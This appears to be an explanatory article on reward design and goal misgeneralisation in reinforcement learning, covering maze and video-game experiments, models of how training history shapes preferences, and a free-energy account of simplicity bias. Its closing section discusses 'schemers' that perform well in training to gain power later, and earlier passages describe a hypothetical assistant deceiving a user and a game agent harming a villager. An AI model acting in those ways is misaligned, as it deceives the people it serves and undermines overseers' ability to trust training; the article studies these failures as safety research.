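# Reward design and training pressure against proxy goals in reinforcement learning

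## Reward, policies and proxy goals

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program tries actions, a scoring rule assigns a number to the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more frequent. Engineers have used the method to make robots walk and to build chess players, and AI developers use it to turn language models into assistants. Nobody shows the program the correct action. The score is its only guidance, and different goals can lead to the same score in training. A program may therefore learn to pursue something that merely coincided with good scores, such as a particular corner of a maze, and keep pursuing it when it no longer earns them. Researchers call such a goal a proxy goal.

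### The mouse and the cheese

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), divides every reinforcement learning problem into an agent, which makes the choices, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that determines this number.

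Several research groups have studied a toy problem in which a mouse moves around a maze containing a piece of cheese. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the maze to an empty 11 by 11 grid surrounded by a wall. The state consists of the positions of the mouse and the cheese, which gives 14,520 possible states. The four actions are moves in the compass directions, and a move into the wall leaves the mouse where it was. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for entering the cell with the cheese, which ends the run, and 0 on every other step. The run also ends, without reward, if the mouse takes too long. The designers also choose where the cheese starts, and the interesting case is when it usually starts in the top-left corner and only occasionally somewhere else.

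A complete run is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so a mouse that reaches the cheese on step T earns a return of γ^(T−1). With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, if the mouse arrives on the fifth step, and about 0.39 if it arrives on the tenth.

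Discounting can determine whether a reward favours speed. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a designer gives a robot in a maze a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount. After a while the robot shows no improvement. Every run that ends in escape has a return of exactly 1, whether it took ten steps or ten thousand, so nothing in the reward favours speed, even though the designer knew that speed was part of the robot's purpose. A reward of −1 for each step before the exit would have fixed this.

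The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes, and it usually gives a probability for each action. Here the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The network takes a picture of the grid as input and outputs four probabilities. In this setting, learning means changing the weights.

Regret measures how far a policy's expected return (its average over many runs) falls short of the best possible return. If the cheese is five steps away and the mouse takes ten, the shortfall on that run is 0.66 − 0.39 = 0.27. A policy with zero regret cannot improve. A policy can have high regret without doing harm, as when the mouse sits in an empty corner. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that an agent can fall short of the best and still do some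 good, and they count a result as detrimental only if it is worse than having no agent at all.

### One training update

Training starts from a network with more or less random weights, so the mouse wanders, and now and then it blunders into the cheese. Policy-gradient methods are a family of algorithms that turn such accidents into skill. Elliott and colleagues use the plainest of them, REINFORCE. For a single action a in a single state s, its update is:

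w ← w + η · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here w is the network's weights, and π(a | s) is the probability that the network currently gives to that action in that state. G is the discounted reward that came after the action, and η is a step size that the programmer picks. The last factor, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in which changing the weights raises the logarithm of the action's probability fastest. So the algorithm makes the action more likely, by an amount that depends on how much reward followed. It adds up these changes to the weights over all the steps of a run and averages the totals over a batch of runs.

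Suppose a mouse is five steps from the cheese and has no preference yet, so it moves in each direction with a probability of 25%. It goes up and reaches the cheese on the fifth step, which makes G about 0.66. Suppose also that the four probabilities are the softmax of four adjustable scores, and that η is 1, which is far larger than anyone would use in practice. One update raises the probability of going up in that state from 25% to about 39%. If the mouse had arrived on the tenth step instead, the update would have raised that probability to only 33%. If it had never arrived, G would be 0 and the probabilities would not change.

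In this basic version, failure doesn't directly lower an action's probability, which falls only when successful actions become more likely. The Stanford course notes *Policy Gradients* describe a common refinement, which subtracts a baseline, roughly the expected return, from G. Actions with worse results than expected then get a negative number, and the algorithm directly lowers their probability. A penalty in reinforcement learning is likewise a smaller or negative number in the same expression, and it applies to whatever the agent did.

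The *Policy Gradients* notes warn that the return from a single run is a noisy estimate of how good each action in it was, and that many unrelated actions can get credit for the same reward. For example, if a mouse is rewarded for finding cheese and walks in a circle first, the circling gets some credit too. Over thousands of runs this error mostly averages out, because circling doesn't reliably lead to finding the cheese.

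The update uses a state, an action, a probability and a number based on the return. It has no term for a goal. When the mouse moves up towards cheese in the top-left corner, the move fits both "approach the cheese" and "approach the top-left corner". The return is the same under either description, and so is the update. Averaging over more runs therefore cannot separate the two goals if the cheese is in the corner in all of them.

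If the policy were a lookup table with a separate entry for each state, the update would affect only this state. But a network uses the same weights for every state, so making "up" more likely for this picture also shifts the probabilities for pictures the network has never processed. The direction of the shift depends on which features the network's computation relied on, perhaps the cheese, the position of the walls, or some of both, and the reward does not determine which. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* similarly argues that reward builds up particular computations inside a network and need not become the agent's goal, though it is disputed whether some agents do come to pursue reward itself.

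### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to pursue. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as one that calls for behaviour similar to the intended goal's in most training situations, but radically different behaviour in some new ones. An agent can come to pursue a proxy goal in two quite different ways.

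In the first case, called reward misspecification, the reward function itself rewards the wrong thing. If the maze's designers had assumed that the cheese would always be in the corner, they might have rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, and a mouse that ignored the cheese would then earn the full reward. Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. They conclude that the reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it.

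*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an everyday example. A household assistant learns a woman's tastes by observing her choices, and she picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it would be more helpful to find her a healthier ice cream. An assistant that infers a reward function from her choices can easily conclude that she values vegetables for their own sake. It will then serve her more vegetables and score well on that reward function.

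The second route is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy learns the wrong goal even though the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) imagines an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange someone's evenings with friends. She likes restaurants, so "arrange meetings where she prefers" and "arrange meetings in restaurants" fit the training equally well. When the pandemic comes, she asks for a video call. An assistant with the second goal still tries to book a table, and in the paper's invented dialogue it falsely reassures her about vaccination to persuade her to go. The case is hypothetical, but the worry is general: some conditions never vary during training, such as the absence of a pandemic, and nobody can list them all beforehand. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) provided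 the first experimental demonstrations, using cheese mazes and video games such as CoinRun.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the reward function would have paid in the new situation. The mouse in the empty corner gets 0 from a reward function that pays for cheese, so the reward was right and the learning went astray. If the corner pays 1, the fault lies in the reward. (The literature also uses the labels "outer" misalignment for misspecification and "inner" misalignment for misgeneralisation.)

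In practice it may be hard to tell whether designers specified the wrong goal or the model generalised badly. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Perhaps the raters had scored mostly innocent questions, and the model had learned to be informative whatever the question. But the raters were also told during training to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have rewarded this answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues don't settle on an explanation. Both failures can also occur together. As Bengio and colleagues (2025) note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the agent can then generalise badly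 from it.

### What "goal" means here

A mouse that bumps into walls in an unfamiliar maze fails because its skills break down, and it pursues no clear goal. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, as when the mouse takes the shortest path to an empty corner. Ngo and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a remedy for failing skills can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because an agent with the wrong goal plans more competently towards it when given a better model of how its surroundings work.

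Saying that the mouse has the goal of reaching the corner predicts that it will go there even when the cheese is somewhere else, and implies nothing about inner experience. Shah and colleagues count a goal as consistent with an agent's behaviour in some setting if the behaviour there can pass for a good solution to the task of achieving that goal. They say explicitly that the agent needs neither an internal representation of the goal nor a desire for it. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour. When the cheese is in the corner, for example, going there is consistent with both the goal of reaching the cheese and the goal of reaching the corner. For misgeneralisation, they require that the agent's behaviour in the new setting be consistent with some other goal but not the intended one, and that the agent be capable of the intended one, meaning that a little further tuning would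 get it to achieve that goal.

Langosco and colleagues give a statistical version of the same idea. They compare two explanations of the agent's observed paths, one in which it pursues some reward and one in which it follows a fixed rule with no aim. If the paths are more probable on average under the first explanation, and the true reward is low, they diagnose goal misgeneralisation. Ngo and colleagues use "goal" more narrowly, for goals that the network represents internally. Saying that an agent has a goal in this sense is a stronger claim, and its observed paths alone can't establish it.

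The behavioural sense is enough to state the problem. With misspecification, the training signal itself is wrong, and it keeps rewarding the proxy until somebody notices and changes the reward function. With misgeneralisation, the reward function already penalises the proxy, since a mouse that goes to an empty corner earns 0 when it could have earned 0.66. But the penalty takes effect only if training includes a distinguishing situation, one in which pursuing the proxy earns less true reward than pursuing the intended goal. When the cheese is in the corner, a mouse that heads straight there has zero regret, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that such mazes never provide a training signal against doing so. Mazes with the cheese in an unusual place may not provide one either, if the mouse picks up the cheese on its way to the corner. It is harder to determine which failures a training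 signal can penalise when the proxy is the approval of the person or system that gives the reward.

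## Which proxy goals agents learn in games and mazes

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play simple video games in which a particular object earned the reward, and then moved or changed that object. Nearly all of their experiments use Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games that automatically generates so many levels that memorising a route is useless. The agents received the pixels on the screen as input and typically trained for 200 million steps across 100,000 levels. Their skills carried over to new levels very well, but their goals often did not.

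### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put it at a random spot within reach. The agent still avoided the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, usually leaving the coin behind. It picked up the coin more often than an agent would by accident if the coin were invisible, so the coin still had some influence.

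They then trained more agents, with the coin at a random spot in a small share of the training levels. A share of just 2% greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. These levels are distinguishing situations, because an agent that runs to the end without the coin earns nothing. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues later studied how rare such levels can be.)

The first maze experiment put the cheese in the upper right corner of every training maze. When the cheese was somewhere else at test, the mouse still went to the corner. The agent also relied on location when the cheese could be anywhere in a small region around the corner during training, and only a fairly large region changed that. A likely reason is that a mouse heading for the corner ends up close to the cheese and so loses little reward, whereas a CoinRun agent that misses the coin loses all of it. If so, how much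 reward a proxy loses matters as well as how often.

A second maze experiment removed location as a clue by placing the rewarded object, a yellow diagonal line, at random positions. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. This counts as a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, because the training reward fitted seeking lines and seeking yellow objects equally well.

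In the last game, keys and chests, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. At test, the agent took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and this delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. The proxy goal here, collecting keys, is a means to the intended goal of opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so finding them was most of the task, and an agent that mainly pursued keys did well.

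Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback. Others have since developed the simplicity explanation mathematically. Key collecting fits the feedback explanation, since an agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests.

### One agent, two proxies

These experiments use PPO, which trains a policy, called the actor, together with a critic that estimates the expected return from each state. The critic's estimate serves as the baseline in the actor's updates. One might hope to learn the agent's goal from which states the critic rates highly.

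Langosco and colleagues tested what the CoinRun critic had learned by comparing its value estimates for 950 images from different parts of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back. But the agent kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it. This suggests that the actor had learned something like "move right", while the critic had learned something like "be at the wall".

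Neither the actor nor the critic had learned to value the coin, even though they shared most of their image-processing layers and trained on the same rewards. They had also learned different goals from each other, so repairing the critic might not repair the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues warn that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every state.

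### Testing for a misplaced goal

Langosco and colleagues tell a wrong goal from a breakdown of skills using a statistical test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The paper starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some things by mechanism and others by purpose, depending on which explanation is easier. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a desire to reach the ground. Either explanation works for a thermostat. The network behind the Go program AlphaGo is an enormous list of numbers, but saying that it wants to win describes its play briefly and well.

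The test turns this into a calculation. A "device" follows a fixed rule that maps what is in front of it, and its last move, to its next move. An "agent" picks a goal and mostly takes the best actions for reaching it. The tester lists possible devices and possible goals, works out how probable the observed path is under each, and averages within the two groups. If both explanations start out equally likely, then

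P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

Langosco and colleagues tried this test on a 20 by 20 grid where any accessible square could be the goal. For paths that led straight to the goal's old position, the estimated probability that an agent had produced them was above 99.9%. It was about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. Paths to the goal's true position also scored above 99.9%, so the test needs its other condition, a low true reward, to distinguish a wrong goal from the right one.

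This test covers only easy cases, and the researchers scripted all of the paths instead of taking them from a trained network. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. It also needs a sensible list of candidate goals, which is hard to write for anything more complex than a grid. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues had also tested the method only in small gridworlds. Marklund and colleagues add that the definition doesn't specify how low a reward must be to count as "low". The diagnosis in CoinRun is therefore based on the agent's observed behavior and on interventions such as the permeable wall.

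*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic objection, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a system's internals. Dennett's approach is largely consistent with this, since it only assesses how well a goal predicts behaviour. For language models, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a different measure, comparing a model's performance on a task with what its abilities would allow. A score of 1 means full use of those abilities and 0 means random performance. But the tester has to specify the task first, so the measure can't discover a proxy that nobody has thought of.

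### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers train language models in several stages with different objectives, and an earlier stage may affect what the model learns in a later one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this effect with agents in 8 by 8 mazes. Each training maze contained a goal object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations of colour and shape for 3 million steps. Then they trained a copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects for another 3 million steps. Including the original 12, this produced 108 agents with different training histories.

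During testing, each agent faced two objects at once. Brown and Young added the color green and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran every agent 100 times on each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps.

To check whether the choices formed a consistent ranking, they borrowed the Elo system from chess. Every object gets a score V for each agent, and the predicted probability of choosing A over B is

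P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

An object that scores 100 points higher than another has a 64% chance of being chosen over it. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Most of the agents' choices fitted a single ranking, even though the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects in training.

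The rankings depended on both stages. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses kept a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds, alongside its new preference for crosses. The second reward was correct and the agent learned to earn it, but no blue diamond ever appeared in the second stage, so the agent never lost reward by pursuing one.

The result was different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent that trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on red crosses. Its attraction to red already led it to the new goal, so it had little to learn about the shape. The reward curves fit this explanation. Performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered, but in some cases it did not drop when the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued.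 Psychologists call the corresponding effect in animal conditioning "blocking". Because of this effect, swapping the order of the two goals could change the final preferences considerably when they shared a feature, but order had no strong effect otherwise.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also built a small mathematical model that predicts an agent's choices from its list of training goals. The actual networks have 4.8 million weights. The model, which they call latent policy gradients, represents each agent by 10 numbers, written w, and gives every object a value:

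v = φ · S w

Here φ is a list of ones and zeros that records the object's colour and shape. S is a table of fixed numbers that determines how fast the agent learns to value each feature and how much training on one feature changes the value it gives to others. If only one object is present, the model agent reaches it with probability σ(v) = e^v / (1 + e^v).

The next step is to simulate training. In each stage without distracting objects, the model changes w by 100 steps of gradient ascent on

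J = σ(v) + τ · h(σ(v))

where v is the value of that stage's goal. The first term favours reaching the goal. The second contains the entropy h, which is largest when the outcome is a coin toss, and its weight τ keeps the model agent from becoming perfect. The gradient works out as

∇J = (1 − τv) · σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)) · Sᵀφ

so learning stops once v reaches 1/τ. The second stage starts from the w that the first one left behind. To predict a test, the model gives the two objects and the outcome "neither" probabilities proportional to e^(v_A), e^(v_B) and 1.

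Both effects of earlier training follow from this. Suppose S treats all features alike with no spillover, w starts at zero, and learning stops once an object's value reaches 1.4, which is close to the fitted figure. Training on a red diamond gives 0.7 to red and 0.7 to diamonds, so a red cross is already worth 0.7 when the second stage begins. Training then splits the remaining 0.7 equally between red and crosses. Red ends at 1.05 and crosses at 0.35, which is half of what crosses would have reached without the first stage. Diamonds stay at 0.7 because the second stage doesn't train on them.

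In reality, features differ and do spill over, so Brown and Young fitted S, τ and the starting value of w to the observed choices. All agents share these 57 parameters. For this fit, they added 190 training histories with distracting objects in the maze, bringing the total to 298 agents. The table compares the model with simpler versions, all fitted to the full data. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. The last column excludes near-ties.

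| Version of the model | Error | Preferred object predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 87.1% |
| No spillover between features | 0.177 | 84.2% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 77.3% |
| Equal probabilities for all outcomes | 0.368 | – |

No model that adds up feature values can have an error below 0.125, and reaching that error requires fitting 2,980 numbers to the agents one by one. The full model also did well on training histories not used to fit it, with an error of 0.153. When Brown and Young fitted it to single-stage agents alone, it predicted two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, about half that of equal guessing.

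A good forecast therefore requires the whole training history, but ignoring the order of the stages barely reduces the model's accuracy. This holds even though reversing the stages changed some agents a great deal. Brown and Young conclude that order accounts for little of the overall variation and that their model may not fully capture its effect. Some of the model's accuracy also comes from predicting when an agent will reach neither object. Its accuracy is 88% overall, but 79% when only the choice between the two objects is considered.

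### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour, while in Brown and Young's mazes shape had more influence on average. Brown and Young see their result as typical of image-processing networks, and cite *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). Ritter and colleagues found that a network trained on photographs matched objects by shape rather than colour 68% of the time on one set of test images and 97% on another. But shape helps to identify objects in photographs, so the network may have learned the preference from its data.

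When the data favour neither feature, networks tend to rely on colour. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained image classifiers on examples in which colour, shape and other features predicted the label equally well. All three kinds of network relied on colour by far the most, which the researchers attribute to colour being simpler to describe. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that colour was the easiest feature to decode from two kinds of network, even before training. Brown and Young's result is surprising given these findings.

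Langosco and colleagues used a residual network, which has connections that skip layers, while Brown and Young used a plain convolutional one. This difference doesn't seem to explain their results, because Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found the opposite of the pattern that would explain them. Their plain networks represented colour more strongly, and their residual networks represented shape more strongly. When the images contained three objects, both kinds favoured colour.

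Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the picture of the original maze to the agent's 64 by 64 pixels erased the line in about half of the levels, but the gem in only about 20%. The agent may therefore have had no red line to choose in many of the test runs. They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and trained over 1,000 agents. Most agents trained on a yellow line still chose a yellow gem over a red line, so poor visibility does not fully explain the preference for the gem. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

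Their explanation is that the agent receives colour as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent may therefore learn to find the yellow line using either the red or the green channel. If it uses red, it can barely detect a green line, so the gem is the natural target. If it uses green, it can detect both objects, and the line also has the right shape. The choice of channel seems to be random, as agents that differed only in the random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and the training levels) made different choices. On black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The explanation is incomplete, because agents trained on a red line against black had only one channel to use and still split about evenly between a yellow line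 and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain this result.

Brown and Young's figures also count against a general preference for shape. In their fitted model, feature strength is 8.9 for crosses, about 6.1 for pluses and rings, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, which is also the colour of the walls. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things. If Brown and Young had used only red and blue diamonds, they would probably have reported that colour dominates. Which feature an agent pursues seems to depend on how easily its network can pick out that feature against the background, and "colour" and "shape" are too coarse to predict this.

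### From mazes to larger models

Similar mistakes occur in bigger agents. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied VPT, a Minecraft-playing network with 250 million weights. Its developers had first trained it to imitate 70,000 hours of human play, then used reinforcement learning to make it craft a diamond pickaxe, a task that starts with chopping down trees. The researchers fixed a villager in brown clothes in place under some green leaves. In roughly 30% of runs the agent punched the villager to death, apparently because it mistook the villager for a tree trunk. The scene was contrived, since villagers who could move ran away and the agent then left them alone. One could also call this a recognition error rather than a wrong goal. The behavioural definition of a goal doesn't separate the two, and the same doubt applies to the yellow gem.

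Larger agents are much harder to study in this way. Jucys and colleagues once gave VPT the logs it needed for its next tool and watched it throw them away and go looking for trees. They needed more than 500 further runs to see it happen again. Chance also affects what an agent learns in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed, and exactly one of them was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Nobody can afford to train a frontier language model 512 times, so a developer has no direct way to find out whether a model's behaviour is typical of its training method or a fluke. Brown and Young have a smaller version of this problem because they trained each of their agents with a single seed.

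The maze experiments show that an agent can end up with a wrong goal even when its reward is correct, and they let researchers change one cause at a time. They don't measure how often this happens in language models, which start reinforcement learning with extensive knowledge from text, whereas most of these agents started from random weights. Brown and Young's forecasts also depend on goals that can be split into a known colour and a known shape. To forecast a language model's goals in the same way, researchers would first have to identify the features of its training tasks that it could learn to pursue, and no list of those features exists.

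## Why training favours simple goals

When two goals earn the same reward, which one an agent learns depends on the inductive bias of the training process. Inductive bias is everything apart from the training data that leads the process to one solution rather than another. Most explanations of proxy goals appeal to a simplicity bias, a tendency to find simple solutions before complex ones, or instead of them.

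Langosco and colleagues point out that nearly every realistic task calls for varied training and offers some proxy goal, so which goal the agent learns depends mostly on inductive bias. They suggest this bias favours proxies partly because proxies may rely on features the network learns more easily. For instance, a mouse can find a fixed corner without recognising cheese.

Their other explanation is that a proxy may provide more frequent feedback, as keys do compared with chests. Only chests earn reward, so this feedback may come through the critic. Once the critic has learned that holding a key raises the expected return, picking one up counts as a better result than expected, and the update reinforces it at once. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. They add that agents with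 limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward if they are trained on a proxy for it.

This account gives no figure for how much simpler a proxy must be for training to favour it, or how much reward it can lose before training stops favouring it.

### Regret against complexity

Elliott and colleagues derive such a trade-off by extending singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour.

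The analysis replaces the training algorithm with an idealised Bayesian learner. The learner begins with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible setting of the weights. After n episodes, it multiplies each setting's probability by e^(−n·G), where G is the setting's regret estimated from those episodes, and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. Settings with high regret lose probability exponentially fast.

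A solution's share of the posterior also depends on the volume of nearby weight settings that do almost as well. Elliott and colleagues measure this with the local learning coefficient, λ. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby settings whose regret exceeds the solution's by less than ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ. When λ is low, this volume is relatively large, so few details of the weights have to be exactly right, and in this sense the solution is simple.

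After n episodes, a difference in regret much smaller than 1/n hardly affects a setting's probability. The relevant ε is therefore about 1/n, and the volume around the solution is about n^(−λ). Multiplying this by e^(−n·G) and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

F ≈ n · G + λ · log n

The solution with the lowest free energy has the largest share of the posterior. The regret term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only with its natural logarithm, so a simple solution with some regret can lead at first and lose to a more complex one later. The lead changes when

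n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret)

Suppose that a cheese-seeking policy has zero regret and that a corner-seeking policy has a λ 10 lower. Suppose also that going to the corner loses half a unit of return in each distinguishing episode and none in the others. The table shows how long the corner-seeking policy stays ahead.

| Share of distinguishing episodes | Regret of corner-seeking | Corner-seeking leads until | Distinguishing episodes by then |
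|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | about 19,800 episodes | about 200 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | about 248,000 episodes | about 250 |
| None | 0 | for ever | 0 |

In the first row, the switch comes when the regret term reaches 99, which equals the proxy's advantage in complexity (10 × 9.9). The odds change abruptly, from more than a billion to one in favour of the proxy after 15,000 episodes to more than ten billion to one against it after 25,000. Making the distinguishing episodes ten times rarer delays the switch about 12.5-fold, so the learner needs only about 25% more of them. In the last row, the odds in favour of the proxy are n^10 to 1, so they keep growing with further training.

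The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log n, and Elliott and colleagues note that a different prior could delay a switch or remove it. They also need two assumptions. The first is that no episode's return exceeds the best expected return from its starting state. This holds if the same action in the same state always has the same result and the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails when luck affects the return. For example, if the best available action is a bet that gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the best expected return is 0.5, and every winning episode exceeds it.

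The second assumption limits the noise in the regret estimates. Near a solution, the variance of an estimated change in regret must be at most a constant multiple of the true change. The first assumption guarantees this for policies with zero regret. For a proxy that loses some reward, researchers have to check the second assumption case by case, unless they use the exact regret instead of an estimate. The theory is therefore best supported for a proxy that never loses any reward in training.

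### Opposing staircases

Elliott and colleagues looked for this trade-off in the 11 by 11 grid with the mouse and the cheese. In their main runs, they put the cheese in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest, with a discount factor of 0.98. The mouse typically went through three phases. At first, it moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was, and bumped into the wall about half the time once it reached an edge. Next, it took a shortest path to the corner, picking up the cheese if it could on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese.

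The grid has few enough states that the researchers could calculate regret exactly. Regret stayed almost level within each phase and dropped suddenly between phases. To estimate λ, they let the weights drift at random around their current values, with a pull back towards low regret, and measured how much regret rose on average. Over 25 runs, the mean estimates were 28, 126 and 329 in the three phases, though individual runs varied widely in the last two. Plotted together, regret and complexity form what the researchers call "opposing staircases", with regret falling in steps as complexity rises.

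The second phase lasted a long time, even though the cheese was in a random cell in 60% of episodes. If the designers had stopped training then, they would have had a corner-seeking mouse despite a correct reward and many episodes in which the cheese was not in the corner.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and the cheese in a random cell in at least 60% of episodes, the mouse instead went directly from the first phase to the third. A discount factor close to 1 barely reduces the reward for arriving late, so a direct route to the corner is only slightly better than wandering there. In the third phase, the estimate of λ slowly fell while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, presumably because the network was finding a simpler way to produce the same behaviour. So λ measures the complexity of a particular arrangement of weights, and two agents that behave identically can have different values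 of λ.

These results support the predicted direction of change, but they don't test the switching formula. Elliott and colleagues treat n as the number of training episodes so far, and they say nobody has worked out how the Bayesian posterior relates to the networks that gradient descent produces. The idealised learner compares all weight settings at once and can jump between distant ones, whereas gradient descent starts from a single setting and moves in small steps. Episode order doesn't affect the posterior, but Brown and Young found that early goals can persist and that reversing two training stages sometimes changed an agent's preferences. A looser theory, that networks learn easy things first, would also have predicted the opposing staircases. The figures of 19,800 and 248,000 episodes therefore illustrate the trade-off but can't be used to estimate how long a real agent needs.

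If the same trade-off applies to larger systems, a policy can come close to the best possible return and still have the wrong goal, if that goal is simple enough. Elliott and colleagues mention acquiring resources or control as one worrying candidate. It helps in many different environments, and a network may be able to represent it more simply than a separate strategy for each environment.

### Counting the goals that fit

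In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers the extreme case of a "schemer", an advanced AI that performs well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. A schemer's ultimate goal need not resemble the intended one, because almost any long-term goal could give it a reason to earn high reward during training. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that ordinary training would produce a schemer, given a somewhat better-than-human system that has coherent goals and understands its own situation.

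Much of his case rests on a counting argument. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, a model that isn't a schemer must want something quite specific to earn full reward: gold coins, something that very closely tracks them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, each over all of time. More goals lead to high reward through scheming than without it, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

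Carlsmith doesn't accept this strict version, because training doesn't pick at random from a list of goals. A city may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but that ratio is little help in predicting where a man who prefers Mexican food will eat. Carlsmith also imagines 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal that earns high reward. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of candidates, it takes only 100 steps to overcome these odds, and a large training run may have more than a million. He settles for a "hazy" counting argument, which holds that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids them.

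The free-energy formula shows when a head start of this kind matters. Odds of 2^100 to 1 correspond to a difference of 69 in free energy, which a regret of 0.005 cancels after about 13,900 episodes. But a perfect schemer has no regret in training, so no number of episodes cancels the difference.

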